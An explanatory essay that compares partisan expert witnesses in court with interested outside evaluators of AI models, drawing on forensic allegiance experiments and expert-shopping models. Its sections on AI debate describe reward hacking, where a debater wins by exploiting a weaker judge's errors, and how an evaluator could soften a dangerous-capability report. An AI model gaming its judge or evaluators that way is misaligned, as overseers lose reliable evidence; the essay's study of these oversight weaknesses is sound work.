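# Lessons from partisan expert testimony for AI oversight panels with interested members

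## What do expert witnesses and AI evaluators have in common?

An expert witness is a specialist who gives a court an opinion on something it cannot judge unaided, such as the cause of an injury or the value of a company. In many countries, the two sides of a dispute choose and pay their own experts. AI developers do something similar when they bring in outsiders to test a model for dangerous abilities. In both settings, people must rely on an interested evaluator, meaning a person, organisation or AI system that gains or loses from the judgment it gives. Judges have complained about this problem for a century and a half, and researchers have measured it, but the question is much newer in AI.

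Experts hired by opposing sides can reach very different answers with the same method, as a dispute over the computer maker Dell shows. In 2013 its founder, Michael Dell, and the private equity firm Silver Lake bought the company for $13.75 a share. Some stockholders thought the price too low and asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to determine the fair value. The stockholders hired Professor Bradford Cornell, who valued the company at $28.61 a share, and Dell hired Professor Glenn Hubbard, who valued it at $12.68. Both used discounted cash flow analysis, which forecasts the money a company will generate and converts it into a present value. Their valuations differed by about $28 billion, and the court, in *Appraisal of Dell* (2016), called such gaps "a recurring problem".

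Most of the difference came from the forecasts the professors put into the method. A consulting firm had prepared several sets for the board committee that handled the sale, and both professors accepted one of them as reliable. Hubbard lowered that set because newer industry figures pointed to falling PC sales. Cornell averaged the same set with another of the firm's forecasts, then averaged the result with a further set of projections, to which he had added $1 billion in cost savings. A reasonable person could defend many of these choices. The judge did a new calculation with inputs from both sides and arrived at $17.62. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in part, in *Dell, Inc. v. Magnetar Global Event Driven Master Fund Ltd*, because the judge had no good reason to give market prices no weight.

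Suppose an AI developer pays an outside body to test a new model before release, and the testers find that it sometimes helps with a dangerous task, though clumsily. They have to decide how hard to push the model, which attempts to count and what to compare it with. Each decision affects the result, much as the forecasts affected the valuation of Dell. The developer would prefer a mild report and will also choose who tests the next model, and there is no opposing expert like Cornell.

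### How experts reach a court

In the adversarial procedure used in the United States and other common-law countries, the parties gather and present the evidence while the judge stays mostly passive. *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation* (Timmerbeil, 2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical patient, Paul, who develops pains and headaches after an appendix operation, pays $20,000 for a second operation and sues the hospital. The only question is whether the first operation caused his symptoms. Most medical experts favour a method that implies it did, while a minority favour one that implies it did not. Paul's lawyer hires an expert from the majority, and the hospital's lawyer hires one from the minority. Each lawyer prepares their own expert to testify and tries to discredit the other side's. Expert testimony is routine in American litigation. Timmerbeil cites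 a survey of 529 Californian civil trials from the mid-1980s, which found that experts testified in 86 per cent of them.

Retained experts are chosen and paid by one side. Under inquisitorial procedure, the usual label for the continental European tradition, the court appoints the experts, and they answer to the court. Continental courts traditionally get their information directly from an expert, according to *Comparative Aspects of Expert Evidence in Civil Litigation* (2009). Under the German code of civil procedure, which Wolf sets out in English in *Legal Evidence in Germany*, the court hearing the case selects the expert. The European e-Justice Portal describes a system in which the court usually works from a register of experts, and a specialist engaged by one party counts only as a private expert.

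(The label "inquisitorial" is a loose one. German civil courts do not go looking for facts, as Chambers' *Litigation 2026* points out; they consider only the evidence that the parties submit. Nor is the American system pure, since federal judges may appoint experts of their own, though they seldom do.)

English law mostly lets the parties hire their own experts, but it tries to limit what those experts owe them. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the section of the civil procedure rules that governs experts, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. A party also needs the court's permission to use expert evidence. The UK Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) adds a test of independence, which an expert passes if a different party, giving identical instructions, would have received the same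 opinion. Courts in New South Wales similarly impose a "paramount duty" to the court and require every expert to agree to follow a code of conduct.

Lawyers disagree about how much such a duty achieves, and Chin, San Roque and McFadden (2020) report both views in *The New Psychology of Expert Witness Procedure*. Supporters expect a code to inform experts who did not know they owed the court a duty, and to influence the rest as an oath does. Critics expect it only to change the format of reports and make them slightly franker, because forming an opinion takes a great deal of professional judgment that courts cannot easily police. The critics seem right about sincere experts, because a duty to be impartial gives little guidance to someone who already feels impartial.

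Whatever the system, the expert only advises, and another person or body must reach a verdict from the evidence. In a German civil case this decision-maker is always a judge, while in an American one it is often a jury. Decision-makers need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, which also makes it hard for them to tell a good opinion from a bad one. Timmerbeil cites David Bazelon, a former American chief judge, for the view that even most judges are illiterate on technical matters, and quotes another lawyer's worry that success may depend on how plausible or self-confident the expert seems.

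### Outside testers and AI debates

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or its safety practices. The developer grants access, and the evaluator runs tests, examines records, and reports to the developer and sometimes to a regulator or the public. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 news article, Krywko writes that access can include the numerical weights that make up the model, the company's internal test results, transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave, and incident reports. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

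According to the same article, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. The article also notes that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves. AI evaluators have no common rulebook like the one for expert witnesses in English courts, who can lose their fee, have their report thrown out and, in extreme cases, face contempt proceedings if they neglect their duty to the court.

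AI systems can also act as the experts. Debate is an oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge who is usually weaker than they are. In a typical experiment, researchers take a question with one right and one wrong answer and give each of two AI debaters a different answer to defend. The debaters can see something that the judge cannot, such as the full text of a story. They take turns arguing and rebutting each other, and then the judge, either a person or another language model, picks an answer. In a variant, one system proposes an answer and a second, the critic, examines it and may argue against it.

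When researchers also train the debaters, they might give a debater a reward of 1 if the judge picks its answer and 0 if not. Training then makes whatever earned the 1 more likely. This rule rewards truth only when the judge does, and researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose when the opponent also knows the material. The danger is reward hacking, where a debater scores well by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

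In consultancy, the comparison case for debate, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge hears no opponent. If judges choose correctly more often after debates than after consultancies, all else equal, the opponent accounts for the improvement.

| Role | Court case with retained experts | Outside test of an AI model | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | The two sides of the dispute | The developer, usually with no opposing party | None apart from the debaters, each tied to one answer |
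| Expert | One or more for each side | Third-party evaluator | Two debaters, or one system and its critic |
| Decision-maker | Judge or jury | The developer's managers, a regulator or the public | A person or a weaker AI model |
| Source of pay | The side that hired the expert | The developer, where it commissions the test | Reward for winning over the judge |
| Source of information | The hiring side's file, plus what the other side must disclose | The developer, through the access it grants | Material that the debaters see and the judge does not |

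The analogy between expert witnesses and AI evaluators is imperfect in important ways. A developer that commissions a test and then decides whether to release the system is both a party and the decision-maker, which no court would allow. When there is one evaluator and no opponent, the arrangement also looks more like consultancy than a trial.

Debate differs from the courtroom in that a debater's reward is in effect a fee that depends on the verdict. The UK Judiciary strongly discourages such fees for human experts, quoting a ruling that a court would consent to one only in "a rare case indeed". The designers of debate adopt this incentive on purpose and trust the opponent and the judge to keep it in check.

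### Three sources of bias

In *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution*, the law professor Bernstein traces the bias of retained experts to selection, unconscious leaning and conscious distortion. These often occur together but need different remedies.

Selection can bias expert testimony before the expert has done any work. Bernstein imagines fifty qualified specialists judging whether a painting is by Picasso, of whom forty-two would call it genuine and eight a fake. A lawyer who needs experts to call it a fake only has to find a few of the eight. The jury then hears several sincere experts on each side and concludes that the question is close, when the field leans heavily one way. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because a party picks whom to hire, or whose opinion to show, from a range of sincere opinions. Nobody has lied or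 changed their opinion, and each expert would pass the English test of independence, since each would have told the other side the same thing.

Adversarial allegiance is the shift in an expert's judgment, after being hired, toward the side that hired them. In the 1870s, the English judge Sir George Jessel described it as a "natural bias to do something serviceable for those who employ you". Money is only part of the cause. The MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation* distinguishes compensation bias, a drift toward whoever pays, from affiliation bias, a drift toward the outlook of the team one has joined, which can occur without any payment. A review article, *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), suggests that just playing a role in an adversarial contest leads people to interpret the evidence in a way that fits the role.

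*Bias in expert witness practice* (Eastman and Rix, 2021) describes a 2019 case against the British Post Office in which one of the defendant's experts became so involved in the litigation that the judge found the expert's evidence not entirely independent. Chiodo foresees a similar problem with evaluators who work inside AI companies, where they get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

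The remaining source of bias is deliberate slanting, where experts shape their opinion to earn a fee or win future work. Rules against outcome-based fees address only part of this, because an expert on a flat hourly rate still knows who might hire them again. In a 2018 English case that Eastman and Rix also report, much of the expert's work came from the claimant or was work the claimant had the power to award. The court found that a fair-minded observer would think there was at least a real possibility of bias, "whether consciously or unconsciously".

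Allegiance and slanting can produce identical reports, and only the expert knows which is at work, if anyone does. The threat of sanctions may deter an expert who shades the truth on purpose, but it has much less effect on one who believes every word. Some writers avoid this problem by sorting biases by cause instead of awareness. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, treats affiliation and compensation together as ways a litigant can shape an expert.

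AI debaters fit this scheme only in part. Researchers assign their answers, so no one selects them for their sincere opinions. But the reward influences them more strongly and precisely than any fee influences an expert witness.

### Bias and noise

Experts also disagree for reasons unrelated to which side they are on. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction, while noise is error that can go in either direction and varies from one expert to the next.

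Take a house whose true value is 100. Four surveyors with no stake in the sale put it at 80, 95, 105 and 120. Four others, all working for the seller, say 118, 119, 121 and 122. The seller's surveyors look more reliable, because they nearly agree. Yet their average is 120, which is 20 too high, while the average of the scattered group is exactly right. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in one formula:

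mean squared error = bias² + variance

For the independent surveyors this comes to 0 + 212.5, and for the seller's to 400 + 2.5.

Adding more opinions reduces noise but not bias. The independent surveyors have a standard deviation of about 14.6. If their errors are unrelated, the average of four surveyors will typically miss by about 7.3, and the average of sixteen by about 3.6. The average of sixteen surveyors working for the seller would still be 20 too high. Correlated errors, which are mistakes that several evaluators make on the same cases, also reduce the benefit of adding evaluators, even when none of them has a stake in the outcome.

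It also matters whether a bias is consistent. Eastman and Rix distinguish fixed bias, which always runs in one direction, from variable bias, which depends on circumstances such as who is giving the instructions. A decision-maker who knows that a surveyor's estimates are always 20 too high can subtract 20. If the bias varies with the client, the decision-maker has to subtract for some clients and add for others.

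Opposite biases cancel only if they are equally large, and there is seldom reason to expect that. The midpoint between the two professors' figures for Dell is about $20.65 a share, some $3 above the trial judge's valuation and almost $7 above the price the buyers paid. Nobody can tell from the gap alone why the professors disagreed. The stockholders may have found a sincere optimist and the company a sincere pessimist, each professor may have shifted toward the client's side after being hired, or two careful people may have differed over the future of the PC. To separate these explanations, researchers need to give many experts the same file and randomly assign each one to a side.

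## How far do experts lean toward the side that hired them?

In an experiment, the American psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues gave 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists the same files on sex offenders and misled them about which side had asked for the work. Their paper, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), reports that experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

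### Identical files, different clients

The participants did not know they were in an experiment. They had accepted free training in two popular methods of risk assessment in return for later spending a day scoring files for an out-of-state "justice system". According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 of them returned three weeks after the training to score files for $100 per file. A retired lawyer working with the researchers met them and said that a large case was under way over whether to confine a group of sex offenders after their prison sentences, which some American states allow when an offender seems too dangerous to release. He told half the experts he was with the prosecution and the other half he was with the defence, talked for 15 minutes and left.

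His talk was fairly mild, judging by the lines quoted in *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013). Speaking as a defence lawyer, he said he wanted the court to understand that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending". Speaking as a prosecutor, he described the offenders his unit took to trial as a select group who were more likely than others to reoffend. He hinted to both groups that they might get more work if the day went well.

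Everyone then scored the same three old cases, with identifying details removed, and some scored a fourth. Only four participants guessed the truth, and the researchers discarded their scores.

The experts used two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, is a list of 20 traits and behaviours that a clinician rates 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. Some ratings are matters of opinion, such as whether a person is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R has a maximum of 12 and is scored mostly from facts in the record, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions.

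On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts. The two instruments have different scales, so the researchers expressed each gap as an effect size called d:

d = (prosecution mean − defence mean) / standard deviation within the groups

The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores scatter. The largest d in the experiment was 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no lean.

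Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, lists the effects by instrument. The significant effects on the PCL-R ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. The effects on the Static-99R ranged from 0.14 to 0.42, and only one of the four cases showed a statistically significant difference on that instrument. The likely reason is that the PCL-R requires more judgment than the Static-99R, which includes items such as the offender's age that leave little room for it. An expert who is unsure about three PCL-R items and rounds each one up adds three points, which equals the average gap, without giving any rating that a colleague would call wrong.

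A judge usually hears one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29 per cent of these pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation in scoring should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. Six points can matter a great deal, because a score of 30 or more is usually taken as a sign of danger.

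Some of that 29 per cent comes from noise. In one case, scores ranged from about 12 to 35 among the prosecution's experts and from about 17 to 34 among the defence's, so experts on the same side disagreed far more than the two averages did. A rough calculation using a bell curve, a three-point lean and a d of 0.7 predicts a gap of more than six points in the prosecution's favour in about 31 per cent of pairs, close to what the researchers saw. With the same scatter and no lean, the figure falls to about 16 per cent. The lean therefore roughly doubled the number of these large gaps, but the experts would often have contradicted each other without it.

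Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that court records alone could not separate selection from allegiance. The experiment assigned experts to sides at random instead of letting lawyers choose them. Apart from chance differences, this spread harsh and lenient scorers evenly between the two groups, so selection cannot explain a consistent gap in their scores. The groups also held similar attitudes toward the laws on confining sex offenders. The researchers looked for traits, such as experience or specialty, that would identify the experts who leaned, and found none. A few extreme scorers did not account for the result either.

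The experiment has two limits that matter for designing a remedy. It had no group working for a neutral client, so it cannot show whether both sides moved or only one did. It also gave the experts a client, a short talk from that client's point of view, and the prospect of more work all at once, so any of these could have caused the lean. The researchers think they measured a weak version of the effect, since a real expert may deal with the hiring lawyers for weeks or months, and may also interview the offender or look for further information.

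### Opposing experts in real trials

Murrie and Boccaccini had first noticed the pattern in court records. In a 2008 study that Short describes, they and their colleagues collected PCL-R scores from 23 Texas cases in which both sides had hired an expert to assess the same offender. The prosecution's experts gave higher scores on average (d = 1.03).

Researchers in Canada have since found much the same in larger samples. *Psychopathy, Expert Testimony, and Indeterminate Sentences* (Lloyd, Clark and Forth, 2010) examined 136 hearings on whether to class someone as a dangerous offender, which can lead to a prison sentence with no fixed end. Experts' PCL-R scores tended to favor the side that hired them. Their diagnoses of psychopathy were correlated with how treatable they thought the offender was, and their opinions on treatability were related to the outcome of the hearing.

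Edens, Cox and colleagues (2015), in *How reliable are Psychopathy Checklist-Revised scores in Canadian criminal trials?*, found 102 cases with at least two scores for the same person. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when experts always give the same score and around 0 when their scores are unrelated. The correlation was 0.59 overall, 0.66 in cases of sexual offences and 0.46 in the rest. These figures reflect disagreement of every kind, including ordinary noise.

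The two Canadian samples included experts appointed by the court, the Crown (the prosecution) and the defence. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, interpret the results from both as consistent with the 2013 experiment.

The newest and largest review has the bleakest results. In *The Use of Psychopathy Assessments in Canadian Case Law*, Larsen, Ades and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,315 court cases from 1980 to 2023. Prosecution experts gave higher PCL-R scores than defence experts (d = 1.08). When the researchers compared only pairs of opposing experts, the intraclass correlation was 0.079 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.34), so a judge who knew the prosecution's score could have predicted very little about the defence's. In 40 per cent of the comparisons, the scores were at least 5.9 points apart.

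Adversarial allegiance probably looks stronger in real cases than it is, because lawyers choose which experts to call. A defence lawyer whose expert agrees with the prosecution has little reason to call that expert, so the pairs of experts that reach a judge will tend to disagree. This selection could explain why the gaps in Texas and Canada are larger than those in the experiment, but so could the experts' longer contact with the lawyers. We cannot tell from court records which explanation is right.

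The Static-99R also seems more open to partisan bias in court than in the experiment. According to Short, Adams and Jung (2020) found 261 Canadian sentencing decisions for sexual assault and compared the experts' Static-99R assessments with their own. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores than the researchers did, but there were too few defence experts for a firm conclusion about them. Experts must also interpret the score by choosing a comparison group and using its reoffending rate to estimate the offender's, so two experts can agree on the score and still give the judge very different accounts of the danger. Otzipka and Volbert cite a study by Chevalier and colleagues (2015) in which the way experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores varied with the side that usually hired them. Those who worked for prosecutors were far more likely to compare the offender with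 a high-risk group.

### Readers of chest X-rays

The widest gap between retained and independent experts comes from American asbestos litigation. Lawyers for people who said that asbestos had damaged their lungs sent chest X-rays to doctors of their choice, all certified to classify such films. In 2004 Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins asked six independent specialists to reread the films. *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the retained readers had found abnormalities in the lung tissue on 95.9 per cent of 492 films, while the six specialists found them in 4.5 per cent of their 2,952 readings. The specialists also rated fewer films as good (33.4 per cent, against 66.5 per cent for the retained readers) and rejected 5 per cent as unreadable, while the retained readers had rejected none.

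The 95.9 per cent figure was almost guaranteed to be near 100, because the films were in the sample as a result of a retained reader calling them positive and a lawyer then using them to support a claim. It does not show how often those readers would find disease in an average worker. The 4.5 per cent figure is more informative, because independent readers should have confirmed far more of the findings if most were sound. In an accompanying editorial, two radiologists noted that earlier research had found differences of about 30 per cent between readers, but never one this large.

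*Disparities Between Asbestosis and Silicosis Claims Generated by Litigation Screenings* estimates that screenings organised for litigation produced 500 to 600 diagnoses of asbestosis per 1,000 exposed workers, when ordinary clinics would have produced 30 to 50. If that is right, the doctors reading the films found disease in about half of everyone screened. That is reason to doubt that the lawyers got these diagnoses just by having thousands of films read and keeping only the mistakes that helped them, because there were too few negative films to discard. But the lawyers had still chosen the doctors, so the figures cannot separate doctors who came to favour the client from doctors hired because they already diagnosed disease too readily, or from doctors who lied.

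A compensation scheme for coal miners with black lung disease, caused by inhaling coal dust, comes closer to separating these. The US Department of Labor pays for a first reading of each miner's X-ray, and the miner and the employer can then ask readers they choose to classify it again. Friedman, De and colleagues (2021), in *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications*, analysed 63,780 readings by 264 doctors and used court records to identify who usually hired each doctor.

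| Who usually hires the reader | Readings | No disease | Simple disease | Severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, in most cases | 18,403 | 92.6% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Employer, more often than anyone else | 3,393 | 78.4% | 19.5% | 2.2% |
| Department of Labor, in most cases | 28,753 | 58.5% | 37.4% | 4.1% |
| Miner, more often than anyone else | 5,973 | 44.9% | 50.4% | 4.7% |
| Miner, in most cases | 6,284 | 24.8% | 67.2% | 8.0% |

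The groups did not all read the same films, but chance can't easily explain how steadily their findings shifted from one client to the other. Some doctors almost always reached the same finding, with 52 reporting no disease in at least 99 per cent of their readings and 18 reporting simple disease in at least 99 per cent of theirs.

Friedman and colleagues also compared the readings doctors did for the government with their other readings. Doctors who had ever worked for employers found no disease in 77.2 per cent of their government readings and 90.2 per cent of the others. For doctors who had ever worked for miners, the figures were 52.3 and 48.4 per cent respectively. The gap between the two groups was therefore about 25 points when they read for the government and about 42 points otherwise. On these numbers, more than half of the larger gap did not depend on who commissioned the reading.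 That would fit lawyers hiring doctors known for rarely or often finding disease, though doctors who depend on employers for work might also favour them out of habit.

The 13-point change among the employers' doctors looks like allegiance, though even this is uncertain. The Department of Labor notes that legal teams, especially those hired by employers, may withhold readings that hurt their case, which would inflate the second figure. But employers have most reason to pay for another reading when the first one found disease, so the films in the second group may well have shown more disease.

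### Experiments with weaker results

Other experimenters have found a lean only in some circumstances, or on some measures. McAuliff and Arter (2016) recruited 100 American experts on how suggestive questioning affects witnesses and asked them to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated case of sexual abuse. They randomly varied whether the prosecution or the defence was asking, and how suggestive the officer's questions were. The lean appeared when the interview was not badly flawed. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, gets this main result backwards in its title.

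When the interview was highly suggestive, experts on both sides planned to testify mostly about its faults. When it was reasonably sound, the prosecution's experts focused on its strengths, while the defence's experts still focused on its faults. Raters who did not know which side an expert was on could see the difference. Short reports a d of 0.84 for the share of statements that favoured the prosecution, which is as large as the biggest effect on the PCL-R. Although the two sides planned to tell the jury about different things, they did not differ significantly in their ratings of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality.

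(The experts were also more willing to testify for the side that the evidence favoured, and forensic psychologists' views on the death penalty are associated with whose cases they accept. Experts therefore do some of the selecting themselves.)

In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues (2020) had students act as expert witnesses and judge whether a child's account of abuse was reliable. They ran three experiments, with 143, 139 and 123 participants. Each student received a case file and a letter of appointment. The letter stressed either the facts that supported the accusation or the facts that cast doubt on it. In all three experiments, the students leaned toward the side their letter favored.

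Arbiyah, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*, then used the same materials and letters with 205 undergraduates, but this time the letters made no detectable difference. This failure to replicate suggests that a letter alone is a weak and unreliable way to create allegiance. Students who will never meet the lawyer or work for the lawyer again have little reason to be loyal.

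Otzipka and Volbert studied a more knowledgeable group, 159 German psychologists and psychology students who had passed a test on how to assess credibility. Each participant read a letter and the notes of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The court's letter gave both sides of the case, while the other two gave only one. The participants then read an ambiguous case file, rated the credibility of the accusation from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence they found most compelling. The researchers scored each list from −1 (every item favoured the defence) to +1 (every item favoured the alleged victim).

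Ratings of credibility did not differ significantly according to who hired the expert (p = .060), but the choice of evidence did (p = .047). Experts hired by the defence scored 0.19 lower on the evidence scale than those hired by the victim's lawyer, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. The court's experts scored between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

A small lean in both the evidence experts stress and the verdict they reach fits the data at least as well as a lean in the evidence alone. The two p-values fall just on either side of the conventional cut-off of .05, and the client explained almost the same share of the variation in both measures, 3.6 per cent for credibility and 3.9 per cent for evidence. Across all participants, the average rating was about 27 out of 100 for those working for the victim's lawyer and 20 for those working for the defence,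 a d of roughly 0.4. The study also had less chance of detecting a small effect because the researchers could not find enough people with the right knowledge to reach their planned 206 participants.

German practice may also have narrowed the differences. Experts there must rule out other explanations, such as a false memory, before they call an accusation credible. Participants in every group gave low ratings and mostly picked evidence against the accusation.

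### Attempts to reason the lean away

The lean may come from looking at a case from only one side, but prompts to consider the other side have not removed it in experiments. Sauerland and colleagues told students in two of their experiments to weigh the arguments for and against the accusation, and in the last experiment they also supplied three different accounts of what might have happened. Arbiyah and colleagues prompted students to think about alternatives before they opened the file, in case the earlier prompts had come too late. This made no difference in either of their two experiments, and the pooled data showed only a very small effect on how guilty the suspect seemed.

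Otzipka and Volbert tested a more demanding technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The analyst draws up a table with the possible explanations along one side and the evidence along the other, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst deletes evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, because it doesn't help choose between them. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the most in its favour.

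About half the participants filled in such a table with three explanations: the abuse happened, the child was lying, or other people had influenced the child's account. The rest followed the usual German procedure, which already requires experts to consider alternative explanations but gives them less structure. The table had no significant effect on the ratings or on the choice of evidence. Of the 31 defence experts who used it, 26 listed only evidence that helped the defence. Their average evidence score was −0.94, compared with −0.80 for defence experts who used the usual procedure. That difference could be due to chance, but it shows no sign of improvement.

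The technique leaves the expert to decide what goes into the table and what each item means. An expert who already favors one side can make dozens of small decisions in its favor and end up with an orderly table that supports it. The participants had no earlier training in the method, and more practice might help, although a pilot study found no benefit from a practice case with feedback.

Short tested whether reminding people of an expert's duty to be impartial, as the English and Australian codes for expert witnesses do, reduces their lean toward one side. In a first experiment, 82 participants judged how coercive a police interrogation had been, and those who had also read material from one side's lawyer and expert tended to agree with that side. In a second, 38 participants all read the defence's material, and some also read about the duty to be impartial. The reminder did not reduce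 the lean. With so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a very large improvement, so it is only weak evidence against such codes.

In surveys covered by *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators named willpower and introspection as ways to correct biased thinking, and they saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. Murrie and Boccaccini found a similar pattern after their experiment, when they sent participants their scores to compare with everyone else's and asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard. Public employees pointed to private practitioners, older experts to younger ones, and newcomers to the experienced.

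An expert's sincere claim to be impartial is therefore poor evidence of impartiality. Through introspection, experts can correct only the biases they notice, and these experts did not notice theirs even with the scores in front of them. Hiding the client's identity is a remedy that does not require experts to notice their own bias.

### When the lean is large

The best evidence that discretion affects how far experts lean is the difference between the PCL-R and the Static-99R in the 2013 experiment, because the same experts used both on the same files. The experiment compared only two instruments, but the study of how experts interpret Static-99R scores supports the same conclusion. A strict scoring rule protects the score from the lean, but the lean can reappear wherever the expert still has a choice, such as when interpreting the score.

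Ambiguous evidence seems to have a similar effect, although of these experimenters only McAuliff and Arter varied ambiguity directly. When the police interview was terrible, the prosecution's experts had little good to say about it. McAuliff and Arter point out that most police interviews are neither terrible nor excellent, so the evidence experts see may usually be ambiguous enough for them to favor the side that hired them.

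Hearing one side's story also matters, but its effect is harder to measure. The letters in the European experiments included selected facts, so participants may have leaned because of what they had read and not out of loyalty to a client. Otzipka and Volbert found that people hired by the defence rated the case about 13 points easier, on a 100-point scale, than people hired by the court. Those hired by the court had read a warning in their letter that the evidence pointed both ways. A one-sided briefing may bias experts partly by making a hard case seem simple.

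All three conditions can arise when outsiders test an AI model, since much of what they know about it may come from its developer. The findings on psychologists and radiologists cannot show how far such testers would lean, but they do suggest where to look. Even if a panel fixes the scoring of a test in advance, an interested evaluator can still choose which tests to run, when to stop trying, and whether to describe a 10 per cent success rate as rare or as one attempt in ten.

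## How does choosing among honest experts produce biased evidence?

Unlike the researchers in the 2013 experiment, real lawyers choose their experts, and this selection can make the opposing sides' evidence differ widely even when every expert is sincere.

Suppose a court needs to value something that is truly worth 50. Qualified experts' estimates follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall between 40 and 60. One side wants a high figure, so it consults five experts, who work independently, and calls only the one with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate will be about 61.6. The other side consults five different experts and calls the one with the lowest estimate, which will average about 38.4.

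The calculation behind these figures is

expected highest opinion = true value + standard deviation × eₙ

Here eₙ is the average of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The formula for the lowest opinion subtracts instead of adding.

| Experts consulted | Average of the highest opinion | Average of the lowest opinion | Standard deviation of either |
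|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 38.4 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 34.6 | 5.9 |

Two experts picked at random would differ by about 11 points on average. Selection has roughly doubled that gap to 23 points, and a judge might wrongly suspect one of the experts of dishonesty.

If both sides consult five experts, a judge who takes the midpoint of their testimony gets 50 on average, which is right. But suppose the side that wants a high figure consults ten and its opponent can afford only two. The first side's expert now says about 65.4 and the second's about 44.4, so the midpoint is 54.9, almost five points in the richer side's favour. Each extra expert adds less than the one before. Going from one to five adds 11.6 points, while going from five to ten adds only 3.8. Limiting the richer side to five would therefore still leave the midpoint at about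 53.

### A test that is bound to succeed eventually

Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, works through a case where experts give a yes-or-no answer. A plaintiff claims that some soil is contaminated, and the defendant denies it. Each expert runs one test, which wrongly reports contamination in 5 per cent of clean samples and misses it in 25 per cent of contaminated ones.

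If the soil is clean, a plaintiff who hires 15 experts has a 54 per cent chance of getting at least one report of contamination. With 100 experts, the chance is over 99 per cent. If the soil is contaminated, a defendant needs fewer experts to get a false report that it is clean, because the test misses contamination more often than it falsely detects it. Three experts give the defendant a 58 per cent chance of at least one such report, and 16 give a 99 per cent chance. On average, a plaintiff would need 20 experts to get one false report in their favour, while a defendant would need only four.

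Lawyers call this expert shopping. Gelbach calls it "expert mining", after the bad statistical practice of running analyses until one gives the desired answer. A single expert who repeated the soil test until it gave the desired result would risk exposure, since the other side can question the expert about the method and ask the court to exclude the result. A lawyer who spreads the same number of tests over many experts is just as likely to get that result, and the expert who testifies has done nothing wrong. Gelbach's model predicts that when enough money is at stake, each side will keep hiring experts until one finds a helpful result. The court then hears one expert for each side whatever the truth is, so it learns nothing from either.

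### Why the number of experts matters

A judge who knew that the expert in the first example gave the highest of ten opinions could subtract 15.4 points and be right on average. The corrected figure would be more accurate than the opinion of one expert picked at random, because the highest of ten opinions varies less from case to case (a standard deviation of 5.9, compared with 10 for a single opinion).

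Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove a general version of this result. If errors follow a bell curve, the best of a known number of draws is more informative to the decision-maker than a single random draw, and the advantage grows with the number of draws. But when large errors in the helpful direction are more common, as in an exponential distribution, selection makes the evidence less informative even if the decision-maker knows the number of draws.

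Courts usually don't know how many experts each side asked. Their position is closer to the model in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), where one person runs a hidden number of experiments and shows another only some of the results. The second person may suspect that results are missing but can't tell how many. Suppose a judge assumes that each side asked five experts, when the first asked ten and the second asked two. The judge will subtract too little from the first side's opinion and add too much to the second's. Both errors raise the midpoint, which is still 54.9 after the correction.

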